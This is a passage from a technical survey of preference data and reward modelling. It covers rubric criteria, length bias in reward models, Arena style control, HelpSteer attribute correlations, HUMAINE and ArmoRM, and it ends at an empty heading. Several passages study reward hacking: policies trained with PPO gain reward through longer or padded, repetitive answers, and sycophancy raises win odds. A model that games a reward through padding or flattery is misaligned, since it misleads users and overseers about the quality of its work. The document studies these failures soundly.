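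The number of features that predict choices also differs between datasets. In Community Alignment, 29 of the 31 described features had a statistically significant effect, compared with 13 of 23 in PRISM and 7 of 22 in Chatbot Arena. Part of the difference is due to statistical power, since Community Alignment was the largest dataset and could therefore establish tiny effects, including one of a single percentage point. But deliberately varying the content of responses also gives annotators more to disagree about and base their choices on. If every preference dataset used independent samples from similar chat models, researchers might conclude that people care mainly about format, tone and refusals.

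The size of the autoencoder also limits how many features the method can report. Movva and colleagues used 32 features for every dataset. They advise using more features for more varied datasets and more active features for longer responses.

### How many criteria are enough

In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) compare several methods on the same data. They study rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a language model uses to score responses. To build one, they show a language model 1,000 preference pairs and ask for 5 to 15 criteria on which the responses in each pair differ. They then repeatedly merge criteria that measure the same thing. For UltraFeedback, this reduced 3,151 criteria to 711, of which only 40 combined at least ten of the original suggestions. So a small number of differences recur across many pairs, while many others appear rarely.

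The final rubric contains 20 criteria for every dataset because the researchers set that number as the target, so it is not an estimate of how many criteria people use. Other methods they ran returned between 1 and 33 criteria. The table gives the number of criteria for two datasets and how well each rubric predicted the recorded preferences. For these figures, the language model DeepSeek-V3 scored both responses on every criterion, and a logistic regression predicted the preferred response from the differences in scores. The accuracy is for pairs not used to fit the regression.

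| Method | HH-RLHF: criteria | HH-RLHF: accuracy | UltraFeedback: criteria | UltraFeedback: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritiQ | 1 | 53.9% | 9 | 81.7% |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 3 | 58.3% | 4 | 66.1% |
| AgentEval | 4 | 59.5% | 4 | 79.9% |
| AutoRule | 19 | 60.2% | 25 | 81.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 20 | 64.0% | 20 | 70.5% |
| PReMISE | 20 | 58.1% | 20 | 80.4% |

CritiQ found only one criterion for HH-RLHF, and it predicted human choices barely better than guessing. Auto-Rubric's 20 criteria did ten points better, so CritiQ's low count doesn't show that the dataset has only one dimension.

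The results on UltraFeedback give more support to the idea that a few criteria suffice. AgentEval's four criteria came within two points of the best result, even though AgentEval derives them from a task description and uses no preference data. However, GPT-4 produced the labels in UltraFeedback, so these accuracies partly measure how well one language model's scores agree with another's. On HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers made the choices, no rubric exceeded 64% accuracy.

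A criterion can distinguish many pairs of responses without predicting which response people prefer. For example, many pairs may differ in brevity, but the shorter response may win only about half the time. Roy and colleagues first selected criteria partly by how often they came up. Language models that used the resulting rubrics to choose between responses matched the recorded preference 65.0% of the time. This rose to 68.6% when the researchers instead kept criteria on which the preferred response usually scored higher.

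Roy and colleagues also report an "effective dimensionality" of 15 for their 20 criteria on UltraFeedback. They compute it from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the criterion scores, which measure how much the scores vary along each independent direction. If s_i is the share of the total variance along direction i, the effective dimensionality is

exp(−Σ s_i log s_i).

The result is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 20 if it is spread evenly across twenty. A value of 15 means that the criteria mostly don't duplicate one another. The calculation does not use the preference labels, so twenty unrelated criteria would give a value of 20 even if only one of them influenced which response won.

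The regression weights are more relevant to the question because they depend on the labels. For UltraFeedback, they were about as spread out as equal weights on 16 of the 20 criteria would be. Yet AgentEval's four criteria predicted the labels almost as well as these twenty. Both findings can hold because the regression penalized large weights. As in the example of length and accuracy, this penalty can give weight to a criterion that overlaps with useful criteria but adds nothing to the prediction itself. Widely spread weights therefore do not show that a prediction needs many criteria.

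A rubric of four criteria is also hard to compare with four of the features that Movva and colleagues found, because a criterion can be much harder to assess than a feature. A short program could check whether a response "uses a list instead of prose", but judging whether an answer is accurate can require knowledge of medicine, law or history, and DeepSeek-V3 used 671 billion parameters to produce each score. In the extreme case, a rubric with the single criterion "is the better response" could predict choices very well, but all the complexity of the preference would remain inside the model that applied it.

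## How much of learned preference is response length

Length is the simplest property that might account for a learned preference, and it is easy to measure by counting tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. But "the effect of length" can refer to three quantities: how well length predicts which response people choose, how well it predicts the scores that a reward model gives, and how much longer, if at all, a language model's answers grow when training optimises them for those scores. A large effect on one does not imply a large effect on the others.

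Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured all three using three sources of preference pairs. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to open-ended questions. Stack pairs answers from Stack Exchange's technical forums and counts the one with more upvotes as preferred. RLCD has no human labels, because a language model wrote a better and a worse response to each prompt by following hidden instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs". For each source, they trained a reward model and then used it to train a language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

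| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average output before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average output after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |

The correlations are calculated across eight responses to the same prompt. WebGPT has the weakest association between length and people's choices but the strongest between length and reward. Its outputs also more than doubled in length.

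### Splitting the gain in reward

PPO raised the average reward in all three settings. To measure how much of the gain came from longer answers, Singhal and colleagues sorted the outputs from before and after training into 20-token length buckets and compared the average rewards within each bucket. They averaged the within-bucket gains, weighted by the number of outputs in each bucket, and called the result the "non-length reward gain". They attributed the rest of the total gain to length.

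Suppose, for example, that a model writes 100 answers before training and 100 after, and that all of them fall into two buckets:

| Bucket | Answers before | Average reward before | Answers after | Average reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 tokens | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 180–200 tokens | 20 | 1 | 80 | 1.1 |

The overall average rises from 0.2 to 0.92, a gain of 0.72. Within the buckets, the gains are only 0.2 and 0.1. Each bucket contains half of the 200 answers, so the non-length gain is the average of these, 0.15, or 21% of the total. The other 0.57 comes from 60 of every 100 answers moving from the low-reward bucket to the high-reward one.

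In the real experiments, the non-length share of the gain was 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. When the researchers repeated the training with a stronger penalty for departing from the original model, the shares were 15%, 19% and 57%. They summarise these results as length explaining 70–90% of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD, although the 2% figure implies 98% for WebGPT under standard training. That figure is also the least reliable, because the comparison requires buckets with outputs from both before and after training, and WebGPT had few of them. The stronger penalty kept the average WebGPT output to 120 tokens, so the estimate that length explains 85% of the gain there is more trustworthy.

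Stack may differ because its answers were already close to the length limit before training, so they could not get much longer. The researchers also suggest that preferences on technical questions depend more on other properties. If the limit is the main reason, the lower share for length does not mean that Stack's reward model rewarded length less.

The calculation also cannot separate length from features that correlate with it. Suppose the reward model in the example above scored answers only by their number of correct facts, and longer answers contained more of them. The rewards could be exactly the same, and the method would still attribute 79% of the gain to length.

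### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with a formula that depends only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|.

The length formula gives the highest reward when an answer reaches the target length L, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI's language models compared the answers. Models trained on the length formula beat the pre-PPO model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Models trained on the learned rewards beat it in 58%, 58% and 63%.

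A judge that just liked long answers could produce this result. To check, the researchers took eight answers from the original model and submitted the longest. On WebGPT, these answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while those from length-only training averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The pattern was the same on RLCD. So training on length must have changed something besides length. The researchers suspect that the penalty for departing from the original model discouraged repetition and other obvious padding, so the model lengthened its answers by making them more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the win rates fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

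The experiment is strong evidence that these learned rewards improved answers little more than a length formula did, at least as judged by the simulated annotators. It is weaker evidence that the annotators preferred length for its own sake.

### How a weak pattern in the labels becomes a strong one in the scores

Length predicts only 55.7% of WebGPT's choices but has a correlation of 0.72 with the reward. Both can be true because the correlation depends on what else contributes to the score. A reward model that had learned only "longer is better" would correlate perfectly with length and still predict only 55.7% of the choices. The actual reward model predicted 61.5%, so it had learned a little more than that. Its preference was simpler than the choices it was trained on because it had failed to learn most of the reasons behind them.

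Singhal and colleagues found further signs of this when they tracked each training pair's margin over several passes through the data. Most margins stayed near zero, so the model never learned to tell the winner from the loser in those pairs. Where the margin was large, the model usually scored the longer response higher, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

In one experiment, the researchers also balanced the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each size of length difference. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to −0.13, and accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On Stack, the correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09, but accuracy was still 61.9%. PPO with this reward model produced answers that averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training. These answers won 57% of comparisons with answers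 from standard PPO. Some of the lost accuracy could be due to the smaller datasets. These two cases are direct evidence that an imbalance in the training pairs can cause a preference for length, since the researchers changed the pairs and kept the base model.

RLCD is the exception, because balancing the pairs lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62. The imbalance therefore cannot have been the main source of the correlation. Some other property that helps predict the preferred response, such as detail, may tend to increase with length in newly generated answers. The base model's existing representation could also contribute, and this experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations.

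In another experiment, the researchers kept the original pairs and added new ones in which a response to the right prompt beat a response to a different prompt. This halved the correlation on WebGPT to 0.35 and raised accuracy slightly, to 62.5%. The new pairs made relevance, like length, an easy property for the model to learn. They also weakened the length pattern a little, because winners tend to be longer and each new pair ranked a response that had lost its original pair above one that had won.

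Whether a reward model favors longer or shorter responses depends on what the labels judge. A brief refusal is often the most harmless reply, and a reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs gave longer responses lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.3. Training a language model against this reward model with PPO did not lengthen its answers.

### Training a second model to absorb length

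Balancing a dataset means discarding human labels. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tried to keep length out of the score without discarding any. They trained two reward models together on HH-RLHF and combined their outputs to predict each choice. The main model had 7 billion parameters, while the other, meant to capture length bias, had 560 million and a higher learning rate. They added random noise to the smaller model's input, which obscured the meaning of a response but not its length.

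If the length-biased expert already predicts the preferred response in a pair from length, the pair's gradient is small, so the main expert learns less about length from it. After training, the researchers kept only the main expert.

The correlation between length and reward fell in all three comparisons: from 0.39 to 0.30 for the base model BLOOMZ, from 0.28 to 0.22 for LLaMA, and from 0.18 to 0.15 for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. With Alpaca, PPO against the main expert produced answers about 15% shorter than ordinary PPO. Human annotators gave these shorter answers a win rate of 57%, counting ties as half, though the researchers note that this evaluation used a limited number of samples.

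Most of the correlation remained, and it is hard to say how much should have been removed, because helpful answers may need more words. The researchers also never gave the length-biased expert a word count or trained it to predict length, so it may have learned other simple patterns too. All these correlations are lower than those Singhal and colleagues reported, but the two studies are not directly comparable. HH-RLHF includes harmlessness pairs, in which people often prefer short replies, and Shen and colleagues calculated their correlations across a whole evaluation set, not among responses to one prompt.

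### Length as a covariate in human votes

Neither study measures how much length matters to people once other differences are taken into account. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, addresses this with a regression. Style control adds the differences in style between the two answers to the site's usual Bradley–Terry formula, in which β is a language model's strength:

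P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z).

Here z contains the style differences and γ contains their coefficients. For length, z is a normalised version of (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B), so it depends on relative length. Before normalisation, answers of 40 and 20 tokens give a value of 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02. The strengths β then rank the models as if their answers had the same style.

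The operators repeated the analysis in April 2025, after the site had become LMArena. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) adds emoji and tone, as classified by a language model:

| Feature | August 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emoji | not included | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | not included | 0.029 |
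| Negative tone | not included | −0.043 |

Length has by far the largest coefficient among these features (0.249), but its effect on a single vote is modest. If two models are equally strong, an answer that is longer by one normalised unit has a 56% chance of winning. Small advantages like this can add up over many votes. Controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

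The coefficients also depend on what the regression leaves out. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111 instead of 0.031, because answers with lists tend to be longer. Leaving out content quality could inflate the coefficient for length in the same way. The post gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and may also make it better.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies a similar correction to a benchmark in which a language model compares each system's answers with those of a baseline. It fits a regression that predicts the judge's preferences from the length difference and other features, then predicts what those preferences would be if the length difference were zero. The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks systems by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98, so the judge had probably favoured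 long answers more than the human voters did.

By 2026, the Arena's operators had extended style control without replacing it. The site, now called Arena, has published its ranking code, which still supports style features. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the leaderboard for models that search the web went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model in August 2025, because style affected those votes differently. The changelog also reports that in May 2026 the operators began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats, and added two more features to correct them. One adjusts for a tendency to favour the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage that models have when the earlier replies came from a model made by the same company. The changelog gives no new coefficients for length.

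### Whether people still choose longer answers

Other recent votes also favour length. For Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users of the company's chat application compared two answers during their own conversations. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. (The percentages don't add up to 100 partly because users could mark both answers as good or both as bad.) These raw win rates include any difference in quality between wordy and terse models, but the association with length remained after the researchers controlled for the models' strengths, formatting and loading time. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

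In the same regression, users were also more likely to prefer answers that took longer to load, even though few people enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a longer wait with more thorough work, or that the analysis may have missed some other difference between the answers. Either explanation could also apply to length, so its association with preference needs careful interpretation.

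Other human data show almost no association between length and preference. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between length and rated helpfulness is 0.08, and HUMAINE, another study of human preferences, found an odds ratio of 0.96 for verbosity, where 1 would mean no association. The results may differ partly because HelpSteer2's annotators rated one response at a time, while Scale's users compared two. Very large differences in length may also affect preference in a way that an average over ordinary differences hides.

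Length could matter mainly because longer answers contain more information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu et al. (2025) ran controlled experiments with language models as judges and found that length affected verdicts through the amount of information in a response. But people can also reward false information, because a confident false claim can look like useful content to a reader who does not check it. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers, and found that answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short.

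If readers like information and dislike padding, both sets of human results could be right. Suppose 100 extra words of information raise an answer's log-odds of winning by 0.5, and 100 words of padding lower them by 0.5. Length then doesn't predict winning in a dataset where the extra words are as likely to be padding as information, but it does in one where they are mostly information, even though readers' tastes are the same. Counterfactual tests, which add words without adding content, can separate these tastes from the dataset's mix of information and padding.

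If longer answers in the training pairs usually contain more information, a reward model can learn to reward length instead of information, as in the earlier example of length and accuracy. PPO can then raise the score with padding that the original annotators would have disliked. *From Lists to Emojis* describes this failure in existing preference models, which favour longer responses even when shorter ones are as good or better.

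## Attribute ratings and reward models with several objectives

In several datasets, raters score each response separately on named qualities, such as correctness and coherence. These scores are relevant to claim (b), that a few factors explain the ratings people give on many attributes. Developers also use them to train multi-objective reward models, which predict a score for each attribute and then combine the scores.

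### HelpSteer's five attributes

For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues asked annotators to rate each response from 0 to 4 on overall helpfulness and on four qualities that they thought would contribute to it:

- Correctness: the response includes all the pertinent facts and no errors.
- Coherence: the response is consistent and clearly expressed.
- Complexity: the response shows intellectual depth, from what anyone with basic language skills could write to what only an expert could.
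- Verbosity: the response includes a lot of detail.

HelpSteer2 kept these attributes but used stronger models to write the responses. It also had at least three annotators rate each response, compared with one for HelpSteer. The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness.

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
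| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

If two attributes each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is r, PCA finds two components with variances 1 + r and 1 − r. The first component is proportional to the sum of the two scores and accounts for (1 + r) / 2 of the total variance. In HelpSteer2, this share is about 97% for helpfulness and correctness but 53% for helpfulness and verbosity, close to the minimum of 50% for two uncorrelated attributes. The five attributes therefore vary along more than one dimension.

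HelpSteer shows a similar overlap. Wang and colleagues report that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains about 72.7% (the square of its 0.853 correlation with helpfulness), so the other three add only about 0.3 percentage points.

These correlations are across all responses, whereas a preference pair compares two responses to the same prompt. The difference hardly matters for HelpSteer2, because only about 2% of the variation in helpfulness in its training data is between prompts, according to *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026). For HelpSteer, *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) reports how often helpfulness and a second attribute favored different responses in a pair, excluding ties on either. This conflict rate was 2.7% for correctness, 6.7% for coherence, 20.2%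 for complexity and 22.6% for verbosity. Preference pairs built from HelpSteer's correctness scores would therefore have nearly the same labels as pairs built from its helpfulness scores.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six reward models on HelpSteer2 and found that the five human attribute ratings explained only 31 to 42% of the variance in each model's scores for responses to the same prompt. Noise in the ratings explains some of the remaining variance. The rest could come from qualities that people value but the five scales miss, or from properties that the reward models should ignore.

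### Similar qualities or a halo effect

One reason helpfulness and correctness could correlate strongly is that their definitions overlap, since a response that leaves out pertinent facts is both less correct and less helpful. The correlation also depends on which responses are rated. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness became a better predictor of helpfulness in HelpSteer2 because nearly all of its responses were coherent, with an average coherence score of 3.64 out of 4, so factual quality did more to separate good responses from bad ones.

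The third possibility is a halo effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to Thorndike (1920) and describes a way to test for it. All participants rate the same attribute of the same thing, but some also read praise or criticism of an unrelated attribute. If this changes their ratings, there is a halo effect. HelpSteer's annotators did not take part in such an experiment, so any evidence of a halo effect has to come from their ratings.

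The low correlation for verbosity does not rule out a halo effect. A detailed response is not necessarily better than a brief one, so a rater who likes a response overall has no reason to score its verbosity high or low.

Rating errors provide a better test. A rating's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from agreed-upon differences between responses. The rest is rater-specific error. If a rater's errors on helpfulness and correctness are independent, they cannot contribute to the correlation between the two scores, so two attributes that both have reliability R can have a correlation of at most R.

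Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that one HelpSteer2 annotator's helpfulness rating has a reliability of 0.62. Averaging k ratings with independent errors raises a reliability of ρ to

R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

which gives 0.83 for three ratings. The observed correlation of 0.943 is higher, so the errors would have to be correlated.

This conclusion depends on how reliability is defined and which ratings it covers. HelpSteer2 collected three to five ratings per response and kept the three that agreed most. It then removed responses whose remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. Together with the contractor's exclusions, these steps removed about half of all annotations. The remaining ratings are therefore highly reliable partly because they were selected for agreement. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski give three estimates of reliability, but caution that these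 describe the raters and not exactly the published scores, which are rounded averages.

| Basis of the estimate | One rater | Average of three | Lowest error correlation consistent with 0.943 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raters | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| One rater against the others | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| The three raters kept | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.34 |

The last column follows from splitting the observed correlation into two parts:

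r = R·ρ_T + (1 − R)·ρ_E.

Here ρ_T is the correlation between the parts of the two scores on which raters agree, and ρ_E is the correlation between the errors. Setting ρ_T to its maximum of 1 gives the lowest possible ρ_E. The calculation assumes that correctness ratings are as reliable as helpfulness ratings. *Poolwise* gives no figure for correctness, but Wang and colleagues found almost identical agreement between annotators on the two attributes (0.793 and 0.791, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

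All three estimates imply that annotators who overrate a response's helpfulness also tend to overrate its correctness. A halo effect, where one judgement influences the other, would produce this pattern. But an annotator who misses a false claim will also score the response too high on both attributes, even if they judge each one separately.

The same equation limits how much of the correlation these errors can explain. Even if they were perfectly correlated (ρ_E = 1), ρ_T would still have to be at least 0.92 under any of the three estimates. Halo effects specific to individual annotators therefore cannot be the main reason the two attributes look alike. A halo effect shared by most annotators could be the main reason, because a shared impression counts as agreement when reliability is measured. For example, a confident tone might make most readers think a response is both more correct and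 more helpful.

There is some evidence that surface features influence several perceived qualities. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), participants perceived longer responses as more factual and covering more viewpoints, with a coefficient of 0.09 for each. Lists and headings were associated with higher perceived helpfulness (0.07) and creativity (0.06). A measure of informational density had almost no association with perceived factuality (0.01). These effects are small, and the density measure may be too crude to detect real information.

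Two experiments would help distinguish between the explanations. Having different people rate helpfulness and correctness would remove the halo effects of individual raters. Changing a response's tone while keeping its facts the same would test for a halo effect that raters share.

### One overall impression in HUMAINE

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026) describes another set of ratings with one dominant factor. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, runs HUMAINE to study how people experience AI models. Each participant talks to two anonymous models about whatever they like, then compares the models on task performance, communication style, interaction fluidity, and trust and ethics, and chooses an overall winner. By June 2026, the study had 23,707 participants from the UK and US and 50,769 decisive votes.

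One factor explained 65% of the variance across the five ratings. Prolific interprets it as an overall judgement that influences the others through a halo effect. If every pair of ratings were equally correlated, that share would imply a correlation of roughly 0.6, which leaves considerable room for separate judgements. In about 17% of votes, participants preferred the losing model on at least one of the four dimensions. In another 41%, some dimensions favoured the winner and the rest were ties.

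Prolific also tried to predict the overall winner from measured features of the conversations, such as length and hedging, and from a language model's quality scores. Accuracy leveled off near 66%. Asking a language model to compare both conversations directly changed this by only about one percentage point.

In another attempt, a language model explained choices after seeing which response had won. The researchers turned its explanations into features, such as whether a response commits to a recommendation, and scored these features without knowing which response had won. Using the features lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. This adds to doubts about the reasons GPT-4o gave for Chatbot Arena votes.

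A share of variance and an accuracy are different quantities, so the match between the 65% factor and the 66% accuracy explains nothing by itself, although Prolific suggests it is probably not a coincidence. If participants chose the overall winner by flipping a coin and then copied that choice to every dimension, one factor would explain all the variance, but no predictor could do better than 50%. If they instead always chose the shorter response as the winner and rated the four dimensions at random, the main factor would explain much less variance, but a predictor could be right every time.

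Better predictors might exceed 66%. Prolific has not yet had the same people judge the same comparisons twice, so it does not know how much of the remaining 34% comes from inconsistent judgments and how much from patterns its predictors missed.

The study also estimated how properties of a response affect its chance of winning. An odds ratio of 1.28, for example, means that scoring one standard deviation higher than the other response on a property multiplies the odds of winning by 1.28, which raises a 50% chance to 56%. The second column adjusts for the overall strength of the two models.

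| Property | Odds ratio | Odds ratio adjusted for model strength |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Substance means how well the response achieved the user's goal, and sycophancy means flattery or undue agreement. A language model scored all three properties, so its biases could affect the results. Sycophancy's apparent advantage is much smaller in the second column because models that lost often for other reasons also differed in how sycophantic they were.

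Substance and sycophancy are almost uncorrelated (0.04), but both make a response more likely to win. A single factor in people's ratings can therefore depend on several unrelated properties of the text. Outside researchers cannot check these estimates because Prolific does not release the conversations.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Helpfulness and harmlessness can favour opposite responses. Detailed instructions for making a weapon would help the person who asked for them but could harm others, while a refusal would do neither. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged the two objectives in separate sessions, so the helpfulness and harmlessness labels apply to different conversations. Differences between the two sets of labels may therefore come partly from the prompts. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, has labels for both objectives on the same pairs of responses, so researchers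 can identify the pairs where the two labels conflict.

Tsoi and Dönmez used PKU-SafeRLHF to train several language models, each with a different weighting of helpfulness and harmlessness. As the weight on helpfulness increased, the average helpfulness score rose and the average harmlessness score fell. This is evidence of a trade-off, although they trained only one model at each weight and used reward models to score the answers.

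One way to combine conflicting objectives in a single score is to give each a fixed weight. In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) represent the weights as a direction in the space of objective scores. Suppose response A scores 60 for helpfulness and 50 for verbosity, while response B scores 55 and 30. Weights of (1, 0) count only helpfulness, so A wins by 60 to 55. Weights of (0.8, −0.6) also penalise verbosity, so B wins by 26 to 18. Different people could have different weights, but any one set of weights produces a single ranking.

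Their space has two dimensions partly because they averaged UltraFeedback's separate ratings for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness into one helpfulness objective before training the language model.

### How ArmoRM combines 19 objectives

Fixed weights can't adjust when the importance of an objective depends on the prompt. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with ArmoRM, a reward model whose weights vary from prompt to prompt.

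They started with an existing Bradley–Terry reward model based on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They froze its hidden layers and fitted a new linear layer that predicts 19 ratings from the final hidden state. The ratings come from eight datasets and include the attributes of HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, safety, and several measures of code quality. Some of the ratings overlap. For instance, the researchers kept two helpfulness scores, one from HelpSteer's human annotators and one from GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, because the raters and instructions differed.

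A second small network, the gate, reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and gives each objective a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose a full answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, while a refusal scores 0.2 and 1.0. For a request to build a weapon, the gate might put 0.8 on safety and 0.2 on helpfulness, so the refusal scores higher, 0.84 to 0.26. The same four scores could arise when a user asks how to "kill" a computer process, if the safety output reacts to the word. If the gate then puts only 0.05 on safety and 0.95 on helpfulness, the full answer scores higher, 0.86 to 0.24.

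Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, and a gate without negative weights could not correct for this. The researchers therefore adjusted each score before applying the gate:

r′_i = r_i − λ_i r_verbosity, and R = Σ g_i(x) r′_i.

Here g_i(x) is the gate's weight for objective i on prompt x. Each λ_i is set so that the adjusted score has zero rank correlation with the verbosity score on UltraFeedback. The correlation may not be zero on other data. Like other length corrections, the adjustment can remove credit that a longer response deserves.

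Finally, they trained the gate on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, again leaving the hidden layers unchanged. On RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model rates the better of two responses higher, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the reward model that supplied its hidden layers. Accuracy rose from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning questions and from 87.8% to 92.2% on safety, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on ordinary chat.

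Because each objective score is a linear function of the hidden state φ, ArmoRM also has a single reward direction for any given prompt. If u_i is the direction for adjusted objective i, the final score is, up to a constant for the prompt,

R = (Σ g_i(x) u_i) · φ(x, y).

This direction changes with the prompt, so ArmoRM can use several directions in total. Its improvement also suggests that the original preference training had not reduced the hidden states to one useful direction. If responses to a prompt had differed only along the original reward direction, any new linear score could only have kept their ranking, reversed it or made them tie. But the experiment does not show how many directions ArmoRM needs. The researchers added new ratings, a verbosity correction and the gate, but did not test how well a single improved set of weights would have performed.

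### Why correlated objectives can fail to improve together

If two objectives have a high correlation, one might expect training to improve both. Tsoi and Dönmez tested this with a variant of DPO that combines helpfulness with a second objective. For each helpfulness pair, the method computes

z = (βd − (1 − w)m) / w

and minimises −log σ(z). Here w is the weight on helpfulness, β is a constant, and d measures how much training has favoured the more helpful response relative to the original model. The margin m is that response's lead on the second objective, as scored by another reward model. When m is positive, the objectives agree and z is smaller, so the pair has a stronger influence on training. When they disagree, the pair has less influence.

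Before this training, they had a reference model answer a set of prompts and used ArmoRM to score its answers on both objectives. The table gives the correlation between these scores and the conflict rate in the training pairs. The last column gives the weights at which both average scores improved.

| Second objective | Correlation | Conflict rate | Both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 0.98 | 2.7% | At every weight |
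| HelpSteer: coherence | 0.91 | 6.7% | At every weight |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 0.10 | 20.2% | At two of five weights |
| HelpSteer: more verbosity | −0.16 | 22.6% | At one weight |
| HelpSteer: less verbosity | 0.16 | 77.4% | Never |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 0.85 | 18.1% | Never |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following | 0.88 | 16.4% | Never |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 0.81 | 19.2% | Never |

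The HelpSteer results largely match expectations, but the UltraFeedback objectives never improved together, despite correlations of 0.81 to 0.88 between them. These correlations are between ArmoRM's scores for the reference model's answers, not GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, so they do not show that the training labels were as strongly correlated.

The failure may also have little to do with a conflict between the objectives. After training on UltraFeedback, some models wrote answers averaging about 970 words, and more than 95% of their answers repeated at least one four-word sequence. Tsoi and Dönmez had the same trained models generate new answers with repetition restricted. The new answers were less than half as long on average, and both objective scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Restricting repetition made little difference to the HelpSteer scores.

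The restrictions changed the content of the answers as well as their length and repetition, and ArmoRM scored all the answers. The answers may have improved, or ArmoRM may simply penalise repetition. Either way, a correlation measured on ordinary answers may not hold for the unusual ones a model writes after training.

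## Do people differ along a few shared dimensions?

ArmoRM adjusts its weights to the prompt, but it still gives a response the same score for every user. Testing whether people differ along a few dimensions requires data that record who made each choice and a model whose weights can vary from person to person.

### Personal weights on shared rewards

Training a separate reward model for each person takes more data than most people provide. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found that such a model needed more than 500 comparisons from its user to perform well. Low-rank models need fewer because people share most of the parameters. Person u's reward for response y to prompt x is

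r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀVw_u.

Here e(x, y) is the response's hidden state. Each of the K columns of V is a reward direction that everyone shares, so e(x, y)ᵀV gives K basis rewards. The vector w_u contains person u's weights on these rewards. If hidden states have 4,096 dimensions and K is 8, we need to estimate only 8 numbers for a new person.

Suppose response A has basis rewards of 2 and 1, and response B has 1 and 3. Someone with weights (0.8, 0.2) prefers A, by 1.8 to 1.4. Someone with weights (0.2, 0.8) prefers B, by 2.6 to 1.2.

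K is the number of basis rewards, and it can be larger than the number of dimensions along which people differ. If everyone had the same eight weights, K would be 8 and people would not differ at all. A basis reward need not correspond to a recognisable taste, such as a liking for humour. If the weights are unconstrained, replacing V with VR and w_u with R⁻¹w_u, for any invertible matrix R, leaves every prediction unchanged.

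### LoRe and reward factorization

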